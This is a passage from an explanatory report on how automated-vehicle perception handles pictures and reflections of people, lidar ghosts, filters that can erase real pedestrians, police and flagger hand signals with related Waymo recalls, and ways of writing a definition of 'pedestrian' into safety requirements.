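Testers can make it harder to train a detector for the test by changing the dummies' clothes and postures and by keeping some designs secret until the day of the test. The simulated wheelchair experiments suggest that unfamiliar designs make a difference, since detectors did worse on designs that were not in their training data. Testers can also park the car and have a volunteer and a dummy of the same size, in the same clothes, cross in front of it at the same distances. If the detector finds the dummy from 60 metres but the volunteer only from 45, its test results overstate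 how early it will detect a real pedestrian.

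## Pictures and reflections of people

Unlike a mannequin, which is a solid object, a person pictured on a billboard or reflected in a shop window is only an image, with no body at that spot for a car to hit. Pictures and reflections need different rules because a reflection usually comes from a real person nearby, who could step into the road.

### Why a camera accepts a flat picture

A camera records the colour and direction of light, but not how far it has travelled. With the camera from the earlier example, which shows a 1-metre object 1 metre away as 1,500 pixels tall, a 1.75-metre adult 20 metres away and a 3.5-metre figure on a billboard 40 metres away both appear about 131 pixels tall. If the print is good, the outline and colours match too, leaving a detector little other information to tell them apart. Its training images are also flat, so it won't learn to reject printed people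 unless annotators have marked them as not real.

Some pictures of people can be identified by their size and position. Many camera systems estimate a person's distance by assuming that their feet are on the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the feet of a billboard figure that starts 3 metres up appear above the horizon, which is impossible for someone standing on level ground. Pictures closer to the road are harder to identify this way. If a bus 10 metres away has a 1.2-metre figure on its side, with its feet half a metre above the road, the same camera sees the feet where those of someone standing 15 metres away would be. A person at that distance would have to be 1.8 metres tall to look the same size, so the system would report an ordinary adult 5 metres beyond the bus.

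The surroundings also help distinguish a picture from a person, since lettering and a frame suggest an advertisement. But a real person standing in front of a poster has the same lettering and frame around them.

Depth is better evidence of whether a figure is a person or a picture, because lidar points from a printed figure all lie on the surface it is printed on, while points from a person's body lie in front of the wall behind.

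A printed figure also moves only with its surface. On a bus travelling at 30 km/h, it moves at 8.3 metres per second while its legs stay still. On a wall, it stays fixed against the surrounding bricks as the car drives past, whereas a real person standing in front of the wall shifts against them. For example, a woman might stand 16 metres ahead of the car and 1 metre out from a wall that is 5 metres to the side of the car's path. After the car has driven 2 metres, she has shifted about 12 pixels against the wall. If she is 40 metres ahead, the shift is less than 2 pixels, which a small tracking error could hide.

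### What cars and detectors have accepted

The review *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements as causes of false detections. It suggests comparing successive frames, because a reflection may be gone in the next one. This doesn't work for an advertisement, which appears in both frames.

Accepting only the most confident detections doesn't solve the problem either. When Braun and colleagues allowed fewer false detections per image, pictures and reflections made up a larger share of the false detections that remained, so many of them evidently had very high confidence scores.

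Two driver-assistance systems on sale in 2020 also treated images as real. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) reported in *Phantom of the ADAS* that a Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a road sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital screen. The Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver, gave false warnings about projected signs.

To detect the fakes, Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to judge an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, and combined the results. This check caught 99.4% of the fakes without rejecting any real object. However, they developed and tested it on road signs, which stand in predictable places. Surroundings are much weaker evidence of whether a person is real, because a person can stand almost anywhere.

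More recent experiments have used pictures of vehicles. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) used posters lying on the road to test detectors that estimate 3D positions from cameras alone. The table shows how often four of these detectors reported an object that wasn't there, under the most lenient of four distance limits (2 metres).

| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Photograph of a vehicle |
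|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% |

The random patterns had much less effect, so the detectors were mostly responding to the vehicle in the picture. BEVDet4D also uses an earlier frame, which should help it detect that a picture is flat. It did slightly better than the single-frame version with one image network but much worse with the other, so a network that has information about movement evidently won't necessarily use it to detect flat pictures.

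*PHANTOM* (2025) reports similar mistakes in simulation, with flat pictures drawn to look solid from one viewpoint. Neither result shows how often a detector would mistake a picture of a person for a real person, and advertisements usually stand upright beside the road rather than lying on it.

### Wrong labels in EuroCity Persons

Mistakes in the ground-truth labels can hide this problem. For *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) examined 78 datasets and drew the published labels onto sample images. In EuroCity Persons, they found reflections on car bodies, passengers behind bus windows and figures on posters labelled "person-group-far-away". Braun and colleagues had given the dataset a separate class for pictures and reflections, so the labels on the posters and reflections are mistakes under its own rules.

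Huang and colleagues group bus passengers with the "fake" people, but the passengers are real, and some will get off at the next stop. Braun and colleagues labeled people behind glass as persons, tagged them, and left them out of the scoring.

Huang and colleagues warn that the wrong labels could mislead a detector during training and reward it for finding people who don't exist. The second point is probably too strong, because "person-group-far-away" appears to be the label for ignore regions. A detector that reports a person on a poster wrongly given this label would earn no credit, but it would also avoid the penalty this dataset normally gives for that mistake.

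The same label also appears on some people walking across a zebra crossing, who are closer to the car than others labelled "pedestrian". If the scoring ignores those regions, a detector isn't penalised for missing these people, which is worse than not being penalised for detecting a person on a poster. Huang and colleagues give examples but no count, so the labelling errors could be rare. Anyone using the dataset to measure false detections from pictures should check these regions first.

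### Reflections and lidar ghosts

A flat mirror forms an image as far behind its surface as the real object is in front. This affects lidar as well as cameras. When a laser pulse bounces off a window, hits a person and returns the same way, the sensor measures the total distance and plots the point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the window is 10 metres away and the person is 3 metres from it, the sensor records points about 13 metres away, behind the glass. These false points, called ghosts, have a person's shape and depth, so the flatness test that identifies a poster doesn't work on them.

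In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) point out that more sensitive lidars also pick up more of these weak reflections. They tested a standard detector on 102 lidar frames recorded around glass entrances and glass-walled walkways. With ordinary processing that kept the three strongest returns from each pulse, the detector reported 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians.

Their remedy uses a lidar that records the strength of the whole returning signal over time, instead of only its main peaks. A network trained on 13,853 labelled frames classifies the peaks as objects, glass, ghosts or noise, and a program deletes the ghosts. This reduced the share of ghosts reported as pedestrians to 1.34%.

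That is a very large improvement, but the figure counts only ghosts, so it doesn't show whether the program also deleted real people. The training labels give some reason to check. The researchers mapped each scene in advance and marked zones behind the glass. They labelled a return in these zones as a ghost if it was more than half a metre from any mapped surface. A real person who walked behind the glass after the mapping would also fit that definition, though experts reviewed the labels and may have corrected such cases.

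Mirrors can produce stronger ghosts than windows. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that mirrors placed at the roadside can make an automated vehicle brake or stop for an obstacle that isn't there. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, designed a filter against such attacks, which works in four steps:

1. It looks for large, flat, upright surfaces that are much brighter than other objects at the same distance.
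2. It picks out groups of points that lie beyond such a surface and whose beams pass through its outline. An opaque mirror would block a direct view of anything there, so the points must be reflections.
3. It checks whether the points are unusually dim, because the light loses strength at the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. In real recordings, the ghosts were only 14–17% as bright as their background.
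4. It normally waits until it has found the same group in at least four scans, then deletes the points.

On nine recordings of a real car passing a mirror, the filter deleted 96.3% of the ghost's points and only 483 of 22.9 million others. Bouferroum and colleagues also ran Autoware in a driving simulator. Without the filter, the car stopped for the ghost in all 20 runs. In five more runs with another car following, the following car rear-ended it every time. With the filter, there were no such stops or crashes. The ghosts in the simulator were reflections of the car itself, but braking for a ghost pedestrian would be just as dangerous for the traffic behind.

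### A reflection can be a warning

Deleting every reflection would discard useful information. Suppose a car is approaching a T-junction with a mirrored shopfront 20 metres ahead. The lidar records a child-sized ghost 26 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, which is 6 metres behind the glass. The real child must therefore be 6 metres in front of the glass, which is 14 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres to the right. A parked van could hide her from direct view. At 30 km/h, the car will draw level with her in 1.7 seconds. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes about 5 metres once the brakes reach full force, so the reflection gives the car time to slow down before she steps out.

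Bouferroum and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs moved reflected points back to their true positions instead of deleting them. A moving car can't always do this reliably, because it needs an accurate estimate of the mirror's angle. At 6 metres from the glass, a 5-degree error moves the calculated position by about a metre. That is accurate enough to justify slowing down, but not to steer around the child.

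### How a filter can erase a person

A man is waiting half a metre in front of a life-size fashion poster, 20 metres from an approaching car. The detector draws boxes of the same size around him and the printed model, each 0.7 metres wide and offset sideways by 0.2 metres from the other. Their overlap is 56% of the total area they cover.

Detectors often report the same person twice, so a standard clean-up step deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes that overlap by more than a set amount, often 50%. Braun and colleagues found that this step also deletes real pedestrians who stand close together. Here, the model on the poster is sharply printed and well lit, so her box scores higher and the man's box is deleted. The picture filter then correctly recognises the remaining box as a poster and deletes it too, which leaves the car with no record of the man even though each step worked as designed.

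Running the filter first would avoid this failure, but the filter could still misclassify the man. If the camera system's distance estimates are wrong by 5%, the error at 20 metres is 1 metre, twice the gap between the man and the poster. The system can't tell that he is standing in front of the wall, and a badly written filter would therefore classify him as part of it. If it kept that classification for a second while he walked towards the kerb, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 14 metres.

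If a woman stands behind the glass end panel of a bus shelter, the laser light passes through the glass to her and back, so the lidar records her true position. But her points lie beyond a flat surface, the beams pass through its outline, and she stays there for many scans, so by geometry alone she looks the same as a reflection. When Bouferroum and colleagues used only the outline test on their recordings, 58% of the points it deleted were reflections.

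Brightness can distinguish the two cases. If the panel reflects 10% of the light and lets 80% through, the light to and from a reflected person bounces off the glass twice, so she returns 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of what she would without the glass. The light to and from the woman behind the panel passes through it twice, so she returns 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Even in clothes that reflect only a tenth as much, she would return 6.4%, still well above the reflected person's 1%.

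Bouferroum and colleagues also offer a version of the filter without the brightness test, because an attacker might manage to make the ghost brighter. That version would protect the woman less. Clear glass often returns too few points to count as a suspected mirror, so she might still be safe, but a panel with reflective lettering could return more. The filter deleted nothing in the car's path on two ordinary city drives, one of which passed a row of shopfronts. Bouferroum and colleagues say that glass facades and wet roads still need a dedicated test.

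In a simulated test with a real pedestrian beside a ghost, the filter deleted at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's lidar points, which is less than one point for someone with only ten. This suggests that the filter would keep most of the points from a person next to a mirror, but the test did not cover a person behind a glass panel.

The filter also delayed suspicious points, releasing them 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. At 30 km/h, the car travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. The planner could instead receive the points immediately, marked as doubtful, and start slowing the car while the filter checks them.

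*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about filtering out images of people. Among the perception faults it simulated, missed detections and blind regions had the highest odds ratios, meaning the strongest link with bad outcomes. A filter causes a missed detection if it deletes a real person, and creates a blind region if it blanks out the area around a known poster.

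### What counts as proof

Most pictures need no filter. The car can ignore a poster behind a wide pavement or a mannequin in a shop window because of its position. A picture on the back of a bus is no closer than the bus, which the car already has to avoid. Filters matter mainly for images that appear to be in the car's path, such as a picture on the road surface or a reflected person who seems to stand beyond a mirror at a bend.

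For those cases, a perception requirement could say: "The system shall treat a detected person as real unless its sensors have measured a flat or mirrored surface and shown that the figure belongs to it." The requirement then has to define the proof:

- For a picture, the measured points across the whole figure must lie in the surface, and the figure must move only with that surface. The measurement error must be smaller than the depth of a human body. If it is larger, the figure still counts as a person.
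- For a reflection, the beams must pass through a surface that the system has located, and there must be evidence that they bounced off it. Suitable evidence is a matching real object at the mirrored position, or a return too dim to have come through the glass. A position behind glass is not enough.
- A low confidence score, an advertisement's frame, a lack of lidar points or a mark on a map does not count as proof, alone or in combination.
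- The decision applies only to that figure, and the system must check it again in every frame. A box marked as an image must never cause the system to delete another box.
- The system keeps a reflection on record as a possible person at the mirrored position.

This rule will cause some unnecessary slowing, because a distant picture on the road may return too few lidar points to prove that it is flat. The car should then slow down until it is close enough to measure the picture's shape.

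Testers should run each scene twice, first with the image alone and then with a real person added. A person standing 0.3 metres in front of a poster and another waiting in a glass shelter would cover both failures above. The car should be parked for safety. Testers should report separate figures for images reported as people and for people the filter erased. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) already proposes a separate count of false detections unrelated to any real pedestrian. That count would cover the poster on its own, but only the second run can show whether the filter erases the person in front of it.

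## Police officers, flaggers and road workers who direct traffic

Cars must not hit a police officer standing in a junction, and while she directs traffic, drivers must also follow her signals, even if the traffic lights show something else. Flaggers, who stop and release traffic at roadworks, and school crossing guards can have similar authority. The Convention on Road Traffic requires road users to obey authorised officials promptly, and it ranks their instructions above signs, lights, road markings and the ordinary traffic rules.

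The label "pedestrian" identifies someone directing traffic as a person on foot but not as a source of instructions, so a car that relies on it can respond wrongly to those instructions. An officer holding back traffic with a raised hand stands still, so a car that treated her only as a pedestrian might wait until a timeout like Autoware's ran out and then drive on. If she stood near the crosswalk and waved the car forward, the car might stay stopped to yield to her.

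Authority to direct traffic works better as an attribute of a pedestrian than as a separate class. The system treats an officer as a pedestrian for braking and side gaps, and separately records that she is directing traffic and what she has ordered. A separate class for officers would take probability away from "pedestrian", as a separate class for wheelchair users does. An officer's authority over a junction also ends when she finishes directing traffic and walks back to her patrol car, though she is still as vulnerable as before.

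### From a person to an order

A car has to get five things right to follow a hand signal:

1. **Find the person.** The detector has to report her as a pedestrian, whatever she is wearing or holding.
2. **Judge her authority.** The evidence includes a uniform, a stop paddle, a parked police car and where she is standing.
3. **Read the gesture.** Many signals are movements, so a single image may not be enough.
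4. **Decide whom it addresses.** An officer often stops one stream of traffic in order to release another.
5. **Hold the instruction.** It stays in force until she changes it, even if a bus drives between her and the car.

If the car got each of the five steps right 97% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵).

The fourth step is partly geometry. Under the convention, an officer who stretches her arms out horizontally stops everyone whose path crosses the line of her arms. Cars approaching her chest or back have to stop, but the signal doesn't apply to cars approaching from her side. At a right-angled junction, a program that misjudges the direction of her arms by more than about 45 degrees could mistake "stop" for "go". An arm pointing at the car is also hard to see. With the camera from the earlier examples, a 0.7-metre arm held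 sideways 40 metres away is about 26 pixels long, but the same arm pointing at the camera is a few pixels wide.

The meaning of a raised arm can depend on the driver's position. Under Germany's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, drivers approaching the junction must wait for the next signal, while those already in it must clear it. A car that recognised the gesture correctly but ignored its own position could stop inside the junction.

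The German code also has a useful rule for the fifth step. After an officer has stopped traffic with outstretched arms, the order stays in force as long as she keeps the same basic stance, even if she lowers her arms. A program that checks only her current pose would treat the lowered arms as the end of the order.

An automated car may lose track of an officer's order when it can't see her. A 12-metre bus crossing at 5 metres per second hides an officer behind it for about 2.4 seconds. If the tracker deletes people after one second out of sight, and the software stores the order as part of the officer's track, the order is deleted too. The car then sees what looks like an ordinary junction, perhaps with a green light. Engineers can avoid this by storing the order with the junction instead. The car would then keep following the order until it had evidence that the order had ended, such as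 a new signal or confirmation that the officer had left and the traffic lights applied again.

### What the datasets record

The nuScenes dataset has separate classes for police officers and construction workers, but these describe a person's occupation and don't indicate whether a car should obey that person. Under the dataset's instructions, annotators label any police officer as one, whether or not the officer is directing traffic. They label someone a construction worker if the person's main purpose in the scene is construction work.

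Officers are also rare in nuScenes, which has 727 boxes for police officers and 9,161 for construction workers. If each officer stayed in view for ten seconds, as in the estimate for strollers, the 727 boxes would represent about 36 officers. The standard nuScenes benchmark merges both classes into "pedestrian", so a detector can get a perfect score without distinguishing officers from other pedestrians.

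Argoverse 2 has a class called "official signaler", which names the function instead of the job. This is closer to what a planner needs, because it can include a flagger and exclude a police officer who isn't directing traffic. But the dataset's detection benchmark omits the class because it has so few examples.

Metwaly and colleagues record occupation as an attribute, which is the right structure because the person is still labelled a pedestrian, but the attribute doesn't show whether she is directing traffic either. None of the three label sets includes the gesture or the traffic it is meant for, so engineers have to get examples of those elsewhere.

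### Reading the gesture

Most research on police gestures uses the official Chinese signals. According to *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), early systems relied on depth sensors, devices worn by the officer or hand-designed measurements of the body, which limited how well they worked in real traffic. Later systems use ordinary video. One neural network marks the officer's joints in each frame, and a second tracks how the joints move over time. Newer versions of the second network represent the body as a graph, with the joints as points and the connections between them as lines, to learn how the parts move together.

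One such recogniser, cited in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), correctly identified almost 97% of gestures and took about 0.625 seconds to do so. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 9 metres in that time, which is acceptable if the officer is visible from a distance. However, the researchers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited, standard set of gestures. The 97% figure covers only the third step, and it doesn't measure how often the program would mistake someone's other movements for a command.

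A lack of good public recordings is part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues surveyed datasets, they knew of only one public set of police gestures. Its 21 videos show people acting out eight Chinese signals, sometimes indoors or on a sidewalk. The labels start later than the gestures to give a program more time to gather evidence, but Huang and colleagues object that this teaches it to answer late. *RSC-GestureNet* describes another public resource, CTPGesture, as full-frame police video with a label for every frame, which makes it easier to compare methods.

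Police signals overlap with the gestures of ordinary pedestrians. *Gesture Matters* (2026) lists an arm raised overhead as a signal to stop or pull over, which traffic police also use, and a hand raised to head height as thanks or a greeting. Swinging an arm from side to side can be a police signal or a pedestrian letting a car go first. The paper uses extra measurements, such as hand speed and the distance between the hands, to separate similar gestures. These may help distinguish a signal to stop from a greeting, but they can't show whether the person has the authority to direct traffic.

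Some robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD cited in *When Stopping Fails*. The paper also cites incidents in which automated vehicles drove through emergency scenes, blocked them or did not obey police gestures.

### Waymo's recall over manual traffic control

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA because its robotaxis might not stay stopped after first stopping for an officer's hand signals, and could then enter the junction without permission. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, takes this description from NHTSA's notice. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles that have Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems and software older than a September 17, 2026 update. That appears to be the company's entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in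 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the remedy, a software update, on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The car had evidently recognised the officer's directions well enough to comply, so a better gesture recogniser alone might not have prevented the crash.

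A crash in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 followed a similar course, although Waymo's report to NHTSA (2026) doesn't identify it as the one behind the recall. The robotaxi stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, then set off once the cross traffic had cleared. One of the officers had directed another car into the junction. The robotaxi slowed to yield, but the two cars collided. Nobody reported an injury. The report doesn't mention anything hiding the officers. Drivers at a stop sign also stop and then go when the road is clear, so the robotaxi may have applied an ordinary rule that the officers had suspended.

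Waymo has had trouble holding stops before. In December 2025, it filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall's fix failed, since most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. So although the completed update for police signals is encouraging, evidence from the road is still needed to show that it works.

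Waymo's other November 19 recall covers a defect that could let cars enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. Rivers reports 11 such incidents between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime. Shortly before that withdrawal, a robotaxi tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The officers were directing traffic by how they drove, so a program that recognizes only arm signals would miss the order.

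### What the law requires

California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful signal from a peace officer in uniform. Other sections cover adult school crossing guards and people a local authority has appointed to regulate traffic, if they wear official insignia. To deploy driverless cars, a manufacturer must certify that it designed them to comply with the Vehicle Code, so the cars must be able to follow these signals.

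Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can send the manufacturer an electronic message about an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This spares firefighters from waving away each robotaxi, but it is too slow for an officer who needs one car to stop immediately.

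Texas law forbids wilfully disobeying a police officer's lawful direction, whether or not the officer is in uniform. The same rule covers directions from flaggers who escort oversized loads and from certain school crossing guards. Driverless cars must be capable of complying with the state's traffic laws. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas added requirements for licences and emergency response plans in 2026, after robotaxis had blocked first responders.

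These provisions set out whom a car must obey, but not how reliably it must recognise them. A perception requirement has to specify that reliability, the recognition distance, and how long the officer may be out of sight.

### Obeying a false signal or ignoring a true one

An automated car will sometimes be unable to determine whether a signal to stop or go is genuine. Whether it should obey depends on which signal it is, because stopping by mistake has very different consequences from starting by mistake.

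| Order | Cost of obeying a false signal | Cost of ignoring a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | a delay, and some risk of a collision from behind | driving into crossing traffic, people or an emergency scene |
| Go through a red light | driving into crossing traffic | a delay, or a blocked emergency vehicle |

Let *p* be the probability that the signal is genuine, *F* the harm from obeying a false signal, and *I* the harm from ignoring a genuine one. Obeying is better when *p* × *I* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *I*).

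Suppose that ignoring a genuine stop signal is 50 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily. The car should then stop if there is more than a 2% chance that the signal is genuine (1 ÷ 51). For an order to drive through a red light, obeying a false order might be 50 times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one, so the car should go only if it is more than 98% sure that the order is genuine (50 ÷ 51). The ratio of 50 is invented, but many other ratios would also give very different thresholds for the two signals.

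Stopping can, however, lead to a rear-end crash. In Los Angeles in January 2026, a Waymo car approaching a green light slowed for a uniformed officer who was standing partly in the road and directing traffic. The car started to change lanes, the light turned yellow, and the car stopped before the junction, where an SUV hit it from behind, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2026). The report doesn't describe what the officer was signalling, so it is unclear whether the stop was a mistake. The crash suggests that a car should brake gently for an unclear signal when it has room.

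A low threshold for stopping also lets pranksters delay a robotaxi by raising a hand. This is a nuisance and could frighten a passenger. But anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so ignoring doubtful stop signals would give passengers little protection.

A 98% threshold for going is harder to defend at an emergency, where an officer may be waving the car out of an ambulance's way. If the harm of ignoring her is 10 units instead of 1, the threshold falls to 83% (50 ÷ 60). The car can lower it further by checking the crossing traffic and moving slowly. If that reduces the harm of obeying a false signal from 50 units to 5, the threshold is 33% (5 ÷ 15). The German code requires this kind of care, since a police signal doesn't release a driver from the duty to watch the road.

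A car that still can't resolve a situation can stop and request help from a person. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that Waymo's remote assistants answer specific requests but don't drive the cars directly. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way. Remote help is a reasonable fallback when a flagger's signal is unclear and the road is quiet, but it can be too slow when officers need the lane cleared immediately.

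### Bystanders, vests and plain clothes

Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* raises the problem of a passer-by who waves a robotaxi through a red light. The passer-by has no authority to do this, so the car should stay where it is. But a pedestrian who waves the car on at a crosswalk is only giving up her own turn, and the car can treat the wave as evidence that she will wait, while still watching for her to change her mind. If a bystander waves frantically for traffic to stop before a bend, the car should slow down, because the wave is a useful warning even though it has no legal force.

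A bright vest is weak evidence of authority to direct traffic, because most people who wear one near a road are doing some other job. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people in vests are directing traffic, and that a program recognises 97% of those who are but mistakes the movements of 3% of the other 95 for signals. It will report about 7.7 people directing traffic, of whom 2.9, or 37%, are not. The car should treat a worker who is only crossing the road like any other pedestrian. It should require more evidence to treat him as a flagger, such as a stop paddle or a position at the start of the roadworks from which he faces the traffic and repeats his signals.

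An officer in plain clothes may have the authority to direct traffic but lack its visible signs. The California offence applies only to officers in uniform, while the Texas one has no such condition. The car can't examine a badge from 40 metres, but it doesn't need to if it follows the two thresholds, which are to stop when she signals "stop" and not to drive through a red light on her signal alone. A police car with flashing lights beside her, or a line of other drivers following her signals, would make it much more likely that she has authority.

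School crossing guards have narrower authority. In California, drivers must follow a guard's signals while the guard is protecting people crossing near a school or is returning to safety afterwards. An automated car should therefore stay stopped until the guard is back on the kerb and the crosswalk is empty, even if the guard has lowered the sign. A child who has fallen behind may be hidden by the bonnet of the next car.

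When two people directing traffic seem to give conflicting signals, the car should first check whether they are addressing the same traffic. At a large junction, one officer may be stopping the northbound lanes while another releases the eastbound ones, and both signals are correct. If a flagger waves the car forward but an officer signals it to stop, the car should wait. The officer may have seen something that the flagger hasn't, and the flagger can wave again once they agree.

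## Ways of writing a definition of "pedestrian" into a requirement

A definition of "pedestrian" must state who belongs in the class, in words that annotators can apply and testers can check. Separate rules for borderline cases, such as people walking bicycles or posters of people, do not do this. Several researchers who have worked on the problem doubt that anyone can write a complete definition.

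### Whether anyone can define the word

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes "pedestrian" as "an inherently unspecifiable concept". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that a specification could use the word "person" instead. That would include wheelchair users, but also every driver and bus passenger. The paper treats finding an unambiguous definition as an open issue.

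The doubt arises because engineers can't write a rule that picks out pedestrians from pixels, so they train a network on labelled examples instead. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that people use machine learning because they cannot specify the task clearly. On this view, the labelled examples are the only definition available.

But the examples come from annotators, who each have their own idea of a pedestrian and may not apply it consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Ordinary walkers are probably easier to label than web pages, but a man on a skateboard may not be. And if testers have only the examples, they can't tell whether a detector that doesn't detect wheelchair users is faulty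 or has correctly learned from the annotators' labels.

A requirement only has to be a rule that people can apply to a scene, not one that a computer could run. An annotator can use the rule "Someone riding an e-scooter is not a pedestrian" to choose a label, although the objection is right that the rule doesn't specify which pixels a program should look for. This standard is much easier to meet, and researchers have tried several ways of meeting at least part of it.

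### A network of related concepts

Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, proposed writing down the concepts that surround a hard word such as "pedestrian" and using them as a benchmark. Barzamini, Shahzad and Rahimi, in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, then built such a network, partly by automatic means. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe how a closely related framework uses one:

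1. Software searches for concepts connected with the word, and for their variations, and vets the results.
2. It identifies which of these concepts appear in the training data.
3. It compares the two sets. The bigger the discrepancy, the worse the dataset.

Barzamini and colleagues used their network to find that a pedestrian dataset lacked wheelchairs. When they added some, a detector trained on the larger dataset detected pedestrians more accurately. This shows that comparing a dataset with the network can find a gap worth filling, though adding wheelchairs could be expected to help. It doesn't show that the network contains every kind of pedestrian. They also checked the network's own coverage against several existing datasets of pedestrians and other people.

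A network of this kind records which concepts are related to "pedestrian", but not which belong in the class. Strollers, crosswalks and mannequins are all related to pedestrians, and someone still has to decide how to treat each. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a sample requirement from Rahimi's work that the detector must find pedestrians on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. He says it isn't clear to him how the method would produce that sentence. The requirement also puts scooter riders in the same class as walkers, even though they move faster.

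### People as the standard

Hu and colleagues avoid defining the object at all. Their requirement is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision about it, the change should not affect the detector's decision either. They turn this into a test in four steps:

1. They choose a change that can happen on the road, such as frost, blur or low contrast, and apply it to images at different strengths. A score from 0 to 1 measures how much worse each image looks.
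2. They show each image to five people for a fifth of a second and ask whether it contains a car.
3. They find the score at which people's accuracy starts to drop significantly. For frost, it was 0.84.
4. They test the detector on images changed by up to that amount. Its accuracy must be no lower than on the original images.

About 2,000 people took part in the experiment, which covered eight kinds of change to images. None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some only just failed, such as ResNet50, a standard network whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1% with added noise. Others did much worse, including one whose accuracy on small, low-resolution images fell by 8 percentage points when the contrast changed. All of these images showed cars or other objects, and nobody in the experiment had to decide what a pedestrian is.

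A second version of the requirement compares the detector's outputs before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels. A detector can therefore pass even if it classifies every e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, as long as it does so in both sunshine and frost.

Berry also uses people as the standard, but for the error rate. Several experts label the same images and then agree on the right answers. The machine's thresholds are the experts' average recall and precision, measured by comparing each expert's original labels with the agreed answers. He adds that the thresholds depend on how people will use the output. In his example, a program searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, and returns 400 images, of which 190 do. Its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. That is acceptable for collecting training images, because people can check 400 images faster than 1,000 and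 discard the wrong ones. In a moving car, nobody has time to check, and more than half of the reported stop signs would not exist.

Both methods are useful for deciding how well a detector must perform, but only once everyone agrees what it should detect. If half of the experts think a skateboarder is a pedestrian and half don't, there is no agreed human answer for the detector to match.

### Conditions that settle some of the cases

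A definition can also be deliberately incomplete. It can combine a sufficient condition, which makes anything that meets it a pedestrian, with a necessary condition, which every pedestrian meets. Cases that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one are left open. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives a sufficient condition based on legs, a torso, arms and a head.

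They acknowledge an obvious difficulty, which they call the grounding problem. The condition uses four other words to explain one that nobody can specify, but "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". They propose writing the condition in a form closer to the image, such as a model of body parts and how they fit together. Programs have successfully detected pedestrians with such models.

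Engineers can use such conditions to generate tests, guide training and monitor the detector while the car drives, according to Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. A simulated braking system called SMIRK does this kind of monitoring. After its network reports a pedestrian, a separate program checks the report against simple physical rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

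A condition can easily be wrong in a contested case. A sufficient condition that counts anything with legs, a torso, arms and a head as a pedestrian includes mannequins unless somebody adds "living", which a camera can't measure. Necessary conditions are more dangerous, because a program that enforces one can reject a real person. A rule against flying that requires a person's feet to be near the road rejects a child on her father's shoulders. A condition that requires visible legs rejects some wheelchair users and anyone standing behind a parked car. Engineers should therefore keep necessary conditions very loose and test each one on the contested cases before using it to discard anything.

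### A list of cases

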